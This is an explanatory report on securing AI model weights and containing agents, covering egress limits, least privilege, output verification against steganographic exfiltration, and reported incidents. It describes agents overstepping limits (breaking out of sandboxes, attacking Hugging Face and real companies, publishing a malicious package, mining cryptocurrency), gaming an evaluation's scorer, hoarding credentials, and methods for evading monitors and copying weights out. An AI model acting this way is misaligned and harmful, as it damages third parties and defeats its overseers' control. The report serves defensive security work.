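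The 2024 report set out benchmarks, and later work has turned parts of it into specifications. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 methods of attack, for laboratories to implement over six to 12 months. It adapts the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, which many companies already use. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to research know-how, which is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across documents, code and people's memories.

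RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth level. In 2025, an essay for IFP, an American think tank, proposed a national effort to reach it. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most concrete attempt so far. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It aims to let laboratories reach the level by 2028 or 2029. The March 2026 version concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, but it also strictly limits access. Nobody may write and run code interactively near the weights, and at least one specially vetted custodian must take part in every two-party decision about weights.

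Smaller organisations that train or adapt their own models need a much shorter list. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) recommends safeguards in proportion to the risk at each stage of a system's life. For weights, its controls include role-based access, hardware-based encryption, storage on secure servers instead of personal machines, and a central inventory of models. An inventory would also help a defender notice an unregistered model file.

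### Anthropic's practice

Anthropic has published more than most developers about who can reach its weights. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and does not correspond to RAND's third level. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company added more than 100 controls, including limits on outbound traffic and an allowlist of programs for employees' computers.

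The second approval makes an attacker who has taken over one account less likely to reach the weights. It gives less protection against insiders who already work with the weights. Anthropic places "sophisticated insiders" outside the standard's scope, defining them as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. An agent that maintains the company's inference servers would meet that definition if it were a person. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was still reducing exceptions and ways around its controls. In 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described the standard as feasible to implement and said the company had kept improving it.

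*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that by April, Anthropic's internal use of agents had outgrown traditional methods of controlling access. The company therefore cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also made internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not consider them a significant danger at that model's capability level, but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

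In summer 2026, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case from the same document in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended the after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. Rules about who may read the weights are hard to rely on while some agents with wide access are unmonitored.

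### Least privilege for agents

Agents often get too much access because they inherit the permissions of whoever starts them, such as a researcher who launches a coding agent from a terminal. The operator can avoid this by giving each agent, or preferably each task, its own identity with a short list of permissions. The operator can then tell from the logs which agent did what, and can suspend one agent without locking out an employee.

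Credentials need particular care because some agents look for more of them than their task requires. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 showed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal pilot use. The report describes a model over-eager to finish its tasks, which is a more ordinary explanation than a wish to escape, but the tokens would give it the same access either way. An agent can't pick up credentials that its machine doesn't hold, so Anthropic asks outside evaluators to keep API keys outside the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a tested model works. A small relay program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so the agent can use the model without seeing the key.

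The credentials an agent needs should expire quickly, and even an hour may be too long. Each copy in Palisade's four-machine chain took about 54 minutes, so a one-hour credential could have lasted for an entire replication. No practical expiry time is short enough to stop copies that share passwords immediately, as the Toronto worm's copies did. A credential that works only from the machine it was issued to is a better defence against that. The operator should also make sure the agent cannot renew its credentials after the task ends.

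An agent rarely needs the right to create cloud machines, start long-running services or open sessions on other computers. If its work requires GPUs, a compute quota limits how many it can use and for how long. A small model can run on one GPU, so a quota is more reliable for limiting the size and lifetime of a copy than for preventing copying altogether.

### Example: a coding agent on a GPU cluster

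Suppose a company with a 64-GPU cluster uses an agent to fix bugs in its training software. The agent runs on one of the company's own models, whose weights are on the cluster's shared storage. At first, a researcher runs the agent from a personal account. The company then limits the agent to the files and permissions it needs to fix bugs.

| Permission | Before | After | Replication step affected |
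|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The researcher's account | A separate account for each task | Gaining access to other machines |
| Credentials | Login keys for every machine; a cloud key valid for a year | One credential, valid for 30 minutes and only from the agent's machine | Gaining access; keeping a copy running |
| New machines | Can rent them with the company's cloud account | Cannot rent any | Gaining access to a machine |
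| Files | All shared storage, including the weights | One code repository and a small test data set | Obtaining the weights |
| Network | Open internet | The repository, the relay and an internal store of software packages | Moving or downloading the weights |
| GPU jobs | Any program on any free GPU | Test jobs on one GPU, for at most 20 minutes | Starting an inference server; keeping it running |
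| Use of the model | API key in a file | Requests through a relay, with a daily limit | Starting a harness elsewhere |

Before the change, the agent had all the permissions it needed to replicate itself. It could read the weights, start a server on another machine in the cluster and launch a second harness there without exploiting any security flaw. A monitoring system that looks for break-ins could classify these actions as a researcher's normal work.

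Restricting the agent's file access does the most to prevent it from copying the company's own model. It would not stop the agent from downloading a public model, as some agents did in Palisade's tests, so the network rule has to block those downloads. The internal store of software packages must not contain model files, or the agent could get the weights from there.

The restriction on GPU jobs is weaker than it appears in the table. A test job runs code the agent has just written, and that code could start an inference server. An allowlist of programs does little if one of the permitted programs runs whatever the agent gives it. The company therefore has to assume that the agent may use a test job to try to start a copy. The attempt should fail or end soon, because the job has no weights to read, no outside connection and a 20-minute limit.

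Tighter permissions for the agent do little to close one route to the weights, because the agent's code eventually leaves its restricted environment. If the company merges that code into its training software, the code will run with the permissions of the training system, which can read the weights. This route concerned Redwood Research most. A second person should review the agent's changes before the merge, especially those that affect storage, job scheduling or network settings.

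The company gives up some convenience. The researcher has to submit large test runs, someone has to maintain the package store, and the agent will sometimes stop because it lacks a permission. For bug-fixing, this inconvenience seems worth accepting.

### Agents that do research

Research agents are a much harder case, because their normal work closely resembles replication. They load checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), modify them, run them on many GPUs and compare the results. Without permission to do these things, they could not do their research, and laboratories now depend heavily on agents. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's internal code as of June 2026. OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold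 in six months.

One option is to keep research agents away from the most sensitive models. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues places experiments that AI models design and run on confined machines with limited privileges, outside the enclaves that hold the protected weights. The agents can write and run code there without a full human review. This works for experiments on small models. But some questions concern the largest model itself, and results from small models do not always carry over to it.

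A laboratory could also put a service between the agent and the checkpoints. For example, the agent could request a particular evaluation of checkpoint 4,200 and get back the scores, without ever receiving a checkpoint file or permission to open one. This resembles the checked functions in RAND's first alternative and suits routine training and evaluation. It is less suitable for original research, because new kinds of experiment often need new functions, and the more freedom the functions allow, the easier it is to use them to extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see a similar weakness in current AI chips, which cannot prevent someone from combining individually permitted operations to extract data.

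RAND's second alternative gives an agent far more freedom. The agent can run any code next to the weights as long as little data leaves. Most experiments produce small results, such as scores and graphs, so the restriction may not hinder research much. RAND suggested a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher and a maximum of 50 accounts. One account would need almost 39 years to copy out the 465 GB version of GLM-5.3, but 50 agents working together could copy out a 22 GB file in about two weeks. RAND acknowledged that the method might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous.

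A limit on output also doesn't stop an agent from running an unauthorized copy of a model inside the laboratory. An agent with weights, GPUs and permission to run any code has all it needs for such a rogue internal deployment. The laboratory must therefore also control what runs on those GPUs, for instance by ending every job at a fixed time and recording which checkpoint each job loaded.

Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, is especially awkward because it often requires reading the weights. RAND noted that popular software for interpretability and debugging met none of its three alternatives. Thiergart and colleagues would put this work inside the enclave, where all code must be tested and signed before it runs. That would be very slow for researchers who explore a model by trying one small piece of code after another.

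Human review takes staff time and can become careless. If a laboratory's agents submitted 1,000 experiments a day and each review took ten minutes, the work would occupy about 21 people full time. Reviewers with that workload would probably start approving requests without much thought. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its checks on training tasks, where people sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

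Developers have responded partly by spending more on security. In an effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. RAND's experts argued most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Anthropic's experience suggests that this harm is real but that a company can tolerate it for a few months. It is less clear whether a company would accept a permanent slowdown if its competitors did not.

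The other response is to automate the review. In 2025 Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code changes, and by 2026 it had automated reviews of infrastructure code before each merge. Unlike people, automated reviewers can keep pace with agents. But if the reviewer and the agent run on the same model, they may share blind spots and, in the worst case, a hidden goal. An automated reviewer is useful for finding requests that people should look at, but its approval should not count as the second approval for access to weights.

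Varying access with the sensitivity of the model is probably the most workable arrangement. Agents can have wide freedom with small or outdated models on confined machines, and use the strongest checkpoints only through a service that returns results. People then need to approve only the exceptions, which are few enough to review properly. A persistent agent might still bypass the service's restrictions, and the laboratory would learn of it only if someone checked the logs.

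### Models whose weights are public

None of these controls stops an open-weight model from spreading, because the developer cannot recall other people's copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the premise that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards in open-weight models "effectively meaningless".

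Public weights are unlikely to disappear. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit them, partly because defenders need capable models too. For example, CBS News reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models that summer to investigate a break-in after safeguards on closed models had blocked some of the work.

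An organisation that runs an agent on an open-weight model may still have good reason to protect a version it has trained on its own data. To prevent replication, though, it has to rely on limits to the agent's other permissions, such as the network, login and GPU rules in the coding example.

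## Can limits on outbound traffic keep model weights inside a data centre?

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a data centre in a given time. Model weights are far larger than most files that thieves want, such as passwords or a company's source code, which can leave a network in seconds. Much of a data centre's legitimate output is just text, so a cap can allow normal work to continue while stretching the time needed to copy the weights out to days or months, which gives someone time to notice.

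Limits on outbound traffic work well for machines that have little reason to send anything out, such as storage servers and training clusters. They work much less well for a popular public service, because its daily output can exceed the size of the weights. Such a service needs narrower limits and a way to check that outgoing text is the model's real answer, not a disguised piece of the weights file.

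### How long a transfer takes

Network speeds are in bits per second and file sizes are in bytes of 8 bits each, so:

time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

The table applies this to the 22 GB version of Qwen3.6-27B, the 119 GB version of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from Palisade's tests, and a model of 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 GB.

| File | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
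| 22 GB | 3 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days |
| 119 GB | 16 minutes | 26 hours | 11 days |
| 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 93 days |

At 1 Gbit/s, an ordinary speed for a server, the 119 GB file could be copied out in about 16 minutes, before anyone had read the first alert. Each copy in Palisade's four-machine chain took under an hour. Under a cap of 10 Mbit/s, transferring even the 22 GB version would have taken about five hours.

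A cap on speed is not enough for small models. At 1 Mbit/s a machine can still send 10.8 GB a day, so the 22 GB file gets out in about two days. The defender also needs a cap on the total sent over a week or a month, set well below the size of the smallest usable copy. This second cap also works against an agent that sends the file in pieces with long pauses.

A tighter cap on outbound traffic makes stealing model weights take longer, but money spent on it is largely wasted if nobody reads the alerts. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chance that a theft finishes undetected as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days. If defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each day, an 11-day transfer succeeds about 9% of the time. At 5% a day, it succeeds 57% of the time. The paper assumes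 only 0.1% a day for a careful attacker, and at that rate even a 93-day transfer would succeed about nine times in ten.

An attacker can compress the weights so that there is less data to move. The best measured result is a reduction of roughly 14 to 16 times from 16-bit weights, with little loss of accuracy. Brown and colleagues report 16 times, but the 1.15 bits per weight they measured works out at about 14. If the larger models compressed equally well, the 119 GB file, which is already at 8 bits, would shrink to about 17.5 GB, and the 1 TB file to about 72 GB, assuming it started at 16 bits.

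| File after compression | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 GB → 17.5 GB | 2 minutes | 4 hours | 39 hours |
| 1 TB → 72 GB | 10 minutes | 16 hours | 7 days |

The result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the recipient has to train the model further before it works properly. A 7-billion-parameter model did much worse, with its score on a standard knowledge test falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it also received far less retraining. Brown and colleagues suspect that very large models may be compressed even further, but they did not test whether such a model would still work. A replica on a hijacked server would struggle to do the retraining unnoticed, but a state could do it in its own data centre, so the second table is the safer guide for a cap meant to stop states.

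Brown and colleagues also tried to protect the weights themselves. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the attacker's cost by only 3–10%. They also tested the older idea of regularly rearranging the weights, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. They could undo this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder. The most practical measure was a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was in use. Investigators can use it to trace a replica to a data centre, though it does not prevent the weights from being stolen. The watermark survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal.

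### When ordinary output exceeds the weights

A cap on total outbound traffic alone can't keep model weights inside a data centre that runs a busy service, because the cap has to allow the service's normal output. A token of English text takes about 4 bytes, so a service that generates a trillion tokens a day sends out about 4 TB a day, or 370 Mbit/s on average. If a thief could use all of that capacity, they could send out 1 TB of weights in six hours, or 119 GB in 43 minutes.

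The output volume is realistic. Redwood Research's February 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company already generated about 100 billion words a day.

The post was still fairly optimistic, because it compared the weights with everything a developer's best model would send out over its lifetime. A developer that expected this output to far exceed the training data would usually do better to spend more on training, so output and training data should stay within a few orders of magnitude of each other. In the post's example, a future 100 TB model writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. If each token took up 0.1 bits, the books would total 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

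That calculation depends on compressing the text very heavily. Redwood Research proposes running a weaker model, whose theft the developer could accept, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts what the strong model will write, so only the corrections need to cross. In a small experiment this brought text below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 bits seemed unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the 8 billion books would take up as much space as the weights. The trillion-token service would send 125 GB a day instead of 4 TB, and sending out 1 TB of weights would take at least eight days instead of six hours.

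A developer can also reduce the number of tokens that leave the data centre. Users already have their own prompts, so nobody needs to send those back, and a model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts can usually stay inside. Even with these reductions, the post put the chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out any theft short of a physical break-in at only about 25%. It gave about 60% to the weaker claim that they would be a useful line of defence. These were the guesses of one author, who did not claim to be a security expert.

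Pictures and sound make the problem much harder. Brown and colleagues modelled an attacker who has taken over an inference server and hides the weights in replies to accounts under the attacker's control. Leaving compression aside, their estimate is:

days = size of the weights ÷ (output per account per day × number of accounts × share of output that can carry hidden data)

They assumed 200,000 such accounts, a hidden share of one tenth, and a 3.6 TB model with 1.8 trillion parameters. With 10 pages of text per account per day, the theft would take about 6,000 days, or 16 years. Adding one image a day cuts this to 118 days. Half an hour of speech cuts it to six days, and half an hour of video to under four hours.

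The differences are so large because the cap has to rise with the size of the largest output the service sends. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model from the servers that produce images, speech and video. The machines that hold the language model's weights then send out only text, so their outbound traffic can be tightly limited. This doesn't protect the video model's weights.

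### Limits by machine, channel and destination

An overall cap fails partly because it lets one machine use the whole allowance. If 10,000 inference servers share the 4 TB a day equally, each needs to send only 400 MB a day. Under that limit, a single compromised server would take about 300 days to send 119 GB, even if it stopped answering users. An attacker who controlled every server could still get the file out in 43 minutes by sending a small piece from each. Separate limits for each server are most useful against an intruder, or an agent, that has reached only a few machines.

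Separate limits for each kind of traffic help because some kinds need far less bandwidth than others. Replies to users may need hundreds of megabits per second, but software administration needs so little that its limit can be thousands of times tighter. An inference server has no reason to upload large files at all. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) also recommends letting a message leave only if it answers an incoming request. A compromised server then cannot start a transfer by itself, because someone outside has to keep sending requests.

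An allowlist of destinations blocks direct routes out of the data centre. If inference servers can connect only to the gateway that passes replies to users, an agent on one of them cannot upload the weights to a rented machine. If the list also includes a site that accepts uploads from anyone, the agent can send the weights out through that site.

For owners of GPU hosts, the allowlist matters more than the cap on outbound traffic, because the cap barely affects an agent that downloads a public model. The cap also doesn't stop a copy from starting on the data centre's own GPUs.

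Some connections need to carry data in only one direction. For example, a training cluster takes in enormous amounts of text over a link that doesn't need to send anything back. In a one-way optical link, the outside end has only a transmitter and the inside end only a receiver, so software cannot reverse it. Redwood Research suggested such cables for data centres that download far more than they upload, but did not know how easy they would be to build. Ordinary network programs expect replies, so the operator has to adapt the software on both sides.

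The outbound connection needs the most care. Redwood Research would choose hardware that physically cannot send the weights quickly, and would split the optical signal so that several independent devices can count the outgoing data. A counter on the inference server gives little protection, since an intruder could alter it.

### Checking that outputs are genuine

These limits leave one large route open, the replies themselves. A compromised inference server could answer users in normal-looking text while choosing words so that the choices encode pieces of the weights. This is steganography, the hiding of data inside something innocent. Rinberg and colleagues detect it by repeating some of the model's work on a machine the attacker does not control:

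1. A trusted gateway records every request, its reply and the random seed, the number that determines which token the model picks when several are plausible.
2. A separate verification server selects some of the replies at random, in a way the inference server cannot predict.
3. It runs the same model on the request and reply with the same seed, and works out which token the model should have picked at each position.
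4. It scores each token in the real reply by how likely an honest server was to produce it.

A difference in output does not by itself prove tampering. GPUs add numbers in varying orders and round them slightly differently, which sometimes changes which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. About 2% of the positions in Rinberg and colleagues' experiments were close enough for this to happen. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep any changes within this normal variation.

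Their rule classes a token as safe if an honest server could plausibly have picked it with that seed. Any other token is suspicious if it is among the model's top few choices (eight in the main results) and dangerous otherwise. This limits the data an attacker can hide, because a free choice among n tokens can carry at most log₂ n bits. That is 3 bits for a choice among eight tokens, about 16 for a choice from a model's whole vocabulary, and none where only one token passes.

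Checking a reply takes much less compute than generating it, because the verification server already has the whole text and can process every position at once, typically at 3 to 10 times the speed of generation. The server can also check only a sample of replies. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models, using 500 real user prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The traffic volume in that example is an assumption, but the 200-fold slowdown does not depend on it.

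The false alarm rate is less clear, since the paper's abstract puts it below 1% of tokens and its introduction gives 0.01%. If replies are 500 tokens long, a 1% rate would flag at least one token in more than 99% of honest ones, and a 0.01% rate in about 5%. At either rate, a security team can't treat every flagged token as an attack and has to combine evidence from many replies. The paper leaves the choice of method to each developer.

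Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied the 2025 rule in the simplest way, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. Over streams of 250 replies, the rule raised a false alarm on at least 98% of honest streams for every model. It also missed every attack by a server that did not know the random seed, because such a server kept to tokens the model ranked highly.

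Their replacement keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after each reply:

new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

Here A is 1 if the reply contains a difference that is hard to explain as rounding, and 0 if it does not. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain such a difference, and λ sets how strongly each reply counts. If q is 10% and λ is 5, a reply with such a difference multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If the server is honest, the score does not grow on average. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200, and the chance that honest traffic ever brings it that high is at most 1 in 200. Allowing for errors in estimating q, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

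The new test caught an attacker who didn't know the seed in all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, usually within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch. For Qwen3-32B, the test caught all attacks that leaked 0.026 bits per token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model for which Rinberg and colleagues reported the 200-fold slowdown, it caught none within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token. The two results are compatible, since Rinberg and colleagues claimed only to slow leaks down. Even so, they give developers a good reason to generate seeds on a separate trusted system and keep them from outsiders.

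A leak of 0.030 bits per token is very slow. An attacker who controlled every server of the trillion-token service and could read every reply would get 3.8 GB a day. At that rate, the 119 GB file would take a month and 1 TB about nine months. An attacker who could read only 0.2% of the replies would need more than 40 years for the smaller file. However, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that such a leak is still fast enough for small secrets. An attacker could get a stolen password out within a few dozen replies, and might be able to use it to reach the weights faster.

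Nobody has tested whether the monitor would catch such an attacker over a longer period. The attacker sends only a few hundred bytes in 250 replies, so sending the 119 GB file would take more than 100 billion. Evidence might build up over that many replies, but not if the attacker stayed within the honest error rate.

Output verification is also limited to detecting tampering with the inference server. Rinberg and colleagues note that it offers no protection when a model reveals its weights as its intended behaviour, which matters particularly for self-exfiltration. If an agent opened the weights file with a tool and copied part of it into a reply, the reply would pass verification because its tokens would be exactly those the model should have produced. File permissions have to prevent the agent from reading the file.

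The method also relies on complete logs and on a verification server that the attacker has not reached. The second condition is easier to meet than it may appear, because the server only has to report which replies look wrong. An extremely tight egress limit therefore does not hinder it, and it can run slowly on simple, well-protected hardware.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic is the clearest public example of a developer that limits outbound traffic to protect weights. When it introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had put "preliminary" bandwidth controls around the environments that hold its weights. Unusual bandwidth use can trigger an alert, and security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic called these controls more experimental than most of its other main measures, which it described as established good practice.

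Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would struggle to get the weights out before being detected. This implies they were not that low in 2025. Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It did report one immediate benefit, which was that setting limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems. Other developers could expect the same benefit, because they can't set sensible limits without knowing what their normal traffic looks like.

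Anthropic also saw the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of its security plans, describes a small-scale trial of isolated networks with a few limited remote connections. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to the updates to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

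The same updates report a prototype of inference verification that runs on Anthropic's production traffic and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all of its internal token traffic, which exposed one extremely rare, harmless fault. That suggests the signing can detect real irregularities at scale, but it is little evidence of how well the prototype would detect a careful thief. Anthropic's stated aim was mainly to detect tampering with its models. The public roadmap, which omits some details for security reasons, gives no error rates or figures for the bandwidth limits.

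### Where a limit is cheap and where it is costly

The cost of an egress limit depends on how much a machine normally has to send.

| Place | What normally leaves | Cost of a tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Model files, to a few known machines | Very low: the operator can block every other destination |
| Training cluster | Logs, scores and graphs | Low |
| Research group's GPU server | Results and code | Low, with an exception for backups |
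| Public text service | Replies to users | Moderate: needs separate limits and output checks |
| Public image or video service | Large media files | High |
| Link between data centres | Whole checkpoints | Very high without an exception |

Storage and training are the obvious places to start limiting outbound traffic, because very little data has to leave them. Some research involves larger outputs. For that work, Redwood Research suggests an intermediate zone beside the data centre, where approved researchers can use the model heavily while a second limit controls what leaves the zone for the outside world. This is somewhat less convenient for the researchers, who have to work on machines in the zone instead of downloading everything to their own.

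A university group can get much of the benefit from a simple firewall rule. If the rule lets the group's GPU server send only 1 GB a day to the internet, copying out a 22 GB model would take 22 days, and few researchers would notice the limit. Someone who needs to publish a large data set can ask for an exception. The group also has to block unapproved downloads.

For public services, the main burden is engineering work. The developer has to run a weaker model outside the boundary for compression, record seeds and replies, and maintain a second, trusted system for verification. Logging every reply may also conflict with promises not to keep customers' data. A tight cap can also cause failures because demand is uneven. A limit set at the daily average would delay replies at busy times, while one set at the peak would leave spare capacity at night that a thief could use to send out weights.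 Limits that rise and fall with the number of incoming requests avoid most of this problem.

Moving checkpoints between sites is the hardest case, because a legitimate transfer looks like a theft. At 10 Mbit/s, a 1 TB checkpoint would take nine days to send, which is too slow for a developer that trains in one place and serves users from another. A 10 Gbit/s link would take 13 minutes, but anyone who could redirect the traffic could steal the checkpoint just as quickly. The developer therefore has to control the destination instead of the speed. It can reserve the fast link for one approved site, encrypt the file with a key that only the receiving site holds, and open the link for a fixed period after two people have approved the transfer.

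Redwood Research also suggested physically carrying the weights between data centres, since a file of many terabytes fits on a few small disks. The training site could then permanently keep a very tight limit on outbound traffic. But this suits a finished model better than a training run spread across several sites, which must constantly exchange large amounts of data.

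## What have agents that left their test environments shown about network isolation?

An isolated network is supposed to leave an agent no route out, whereas a bandwidth cap only slows the theft of model weights. Isolation matters most in tests of hacking ability, because developers switch off some of a model's other safeguards to see what it can do. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the team behind ROME (a model trained on Alibaba's cloud) reported that agents had reached systems outside the environments meant to contain them.

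No published account describes an agent copying a model's weights out, and Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself. The incidents are still useful evidence about network boundaries, because an agent that can reach the internet from a sandbox could use that access to download a public model or send files out, whatever its original purpose.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
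| Meant to be closed | Internet access; contact between agents | Internet access | Everything outside the sandbox |
| Open in practice | A package server with its own internet connection | A direct internet connection | Outbound connections from training servers |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring | Anthropic, in a review of old records | Alibaba Cloud's firewall |
| Delay | 11 days from the July escape to the alert that made OpenAI stop the tests | At least 12 weeks for the earliest case | Several runs before the team traced the alerts to the agent |

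### OpenAI's package mirror

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to exploit a software flaw. When OpenAI ran it in July 2026, each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. The sandboxes could reach a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of free software so agents can install it without going online. The mirror ran software called Artifactory and had its own internet connection for fetching packages.

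Agents had been misusing the mirror for months, according to OpenAI's technical report. During training runs in May they left notes for each other on it, and by 26 May they had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through it. On 4 July their heavy use crashed the mirror. Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it, so they rebuilt it, removed the login that the sandboxes shared and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

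METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, worked with Redwood Research to investigate the following days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board on the mirror. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own timeline, which also describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

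The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and used logins that people had left exposed online. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access in several clusters.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the discovery to an alert system in which language models sort through security data and pick out related signals. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in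 had affected its data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and linked the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI later stopped all use of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, moved its weights to restricted storage and began replacing the encryption keys.

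### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which had resulted in break-ins at three real organisations. In all six, Claude was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, where the goal is to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test environments belonged to Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude could get out without breaking through any barrier.

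The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised each time that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further into its infrastructure.
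- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had found all three by the next day, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for months and nobody had looked. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed either. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package, but nobody traced it to the test as a result.

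### ROME and the firewall alerts

*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, describes an incident during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal machines and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured outbound rule or an outside attacker.

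The violations recurred at irregular times over several runs. When team members compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started those actions itself, although they weren't part of any task. In one case it had opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from the server to an outside address that someone there could have used to send commands back. It had also used the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

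The developers regard this as a side effect of reinforcement learning, but the paper's short account does not test that interpretation against other explanations. The cause matters less for network defence than what mining requires, which is permission to run a program on a GPU and a connection to the outside. A replica that downloads its weights needs the same two things.

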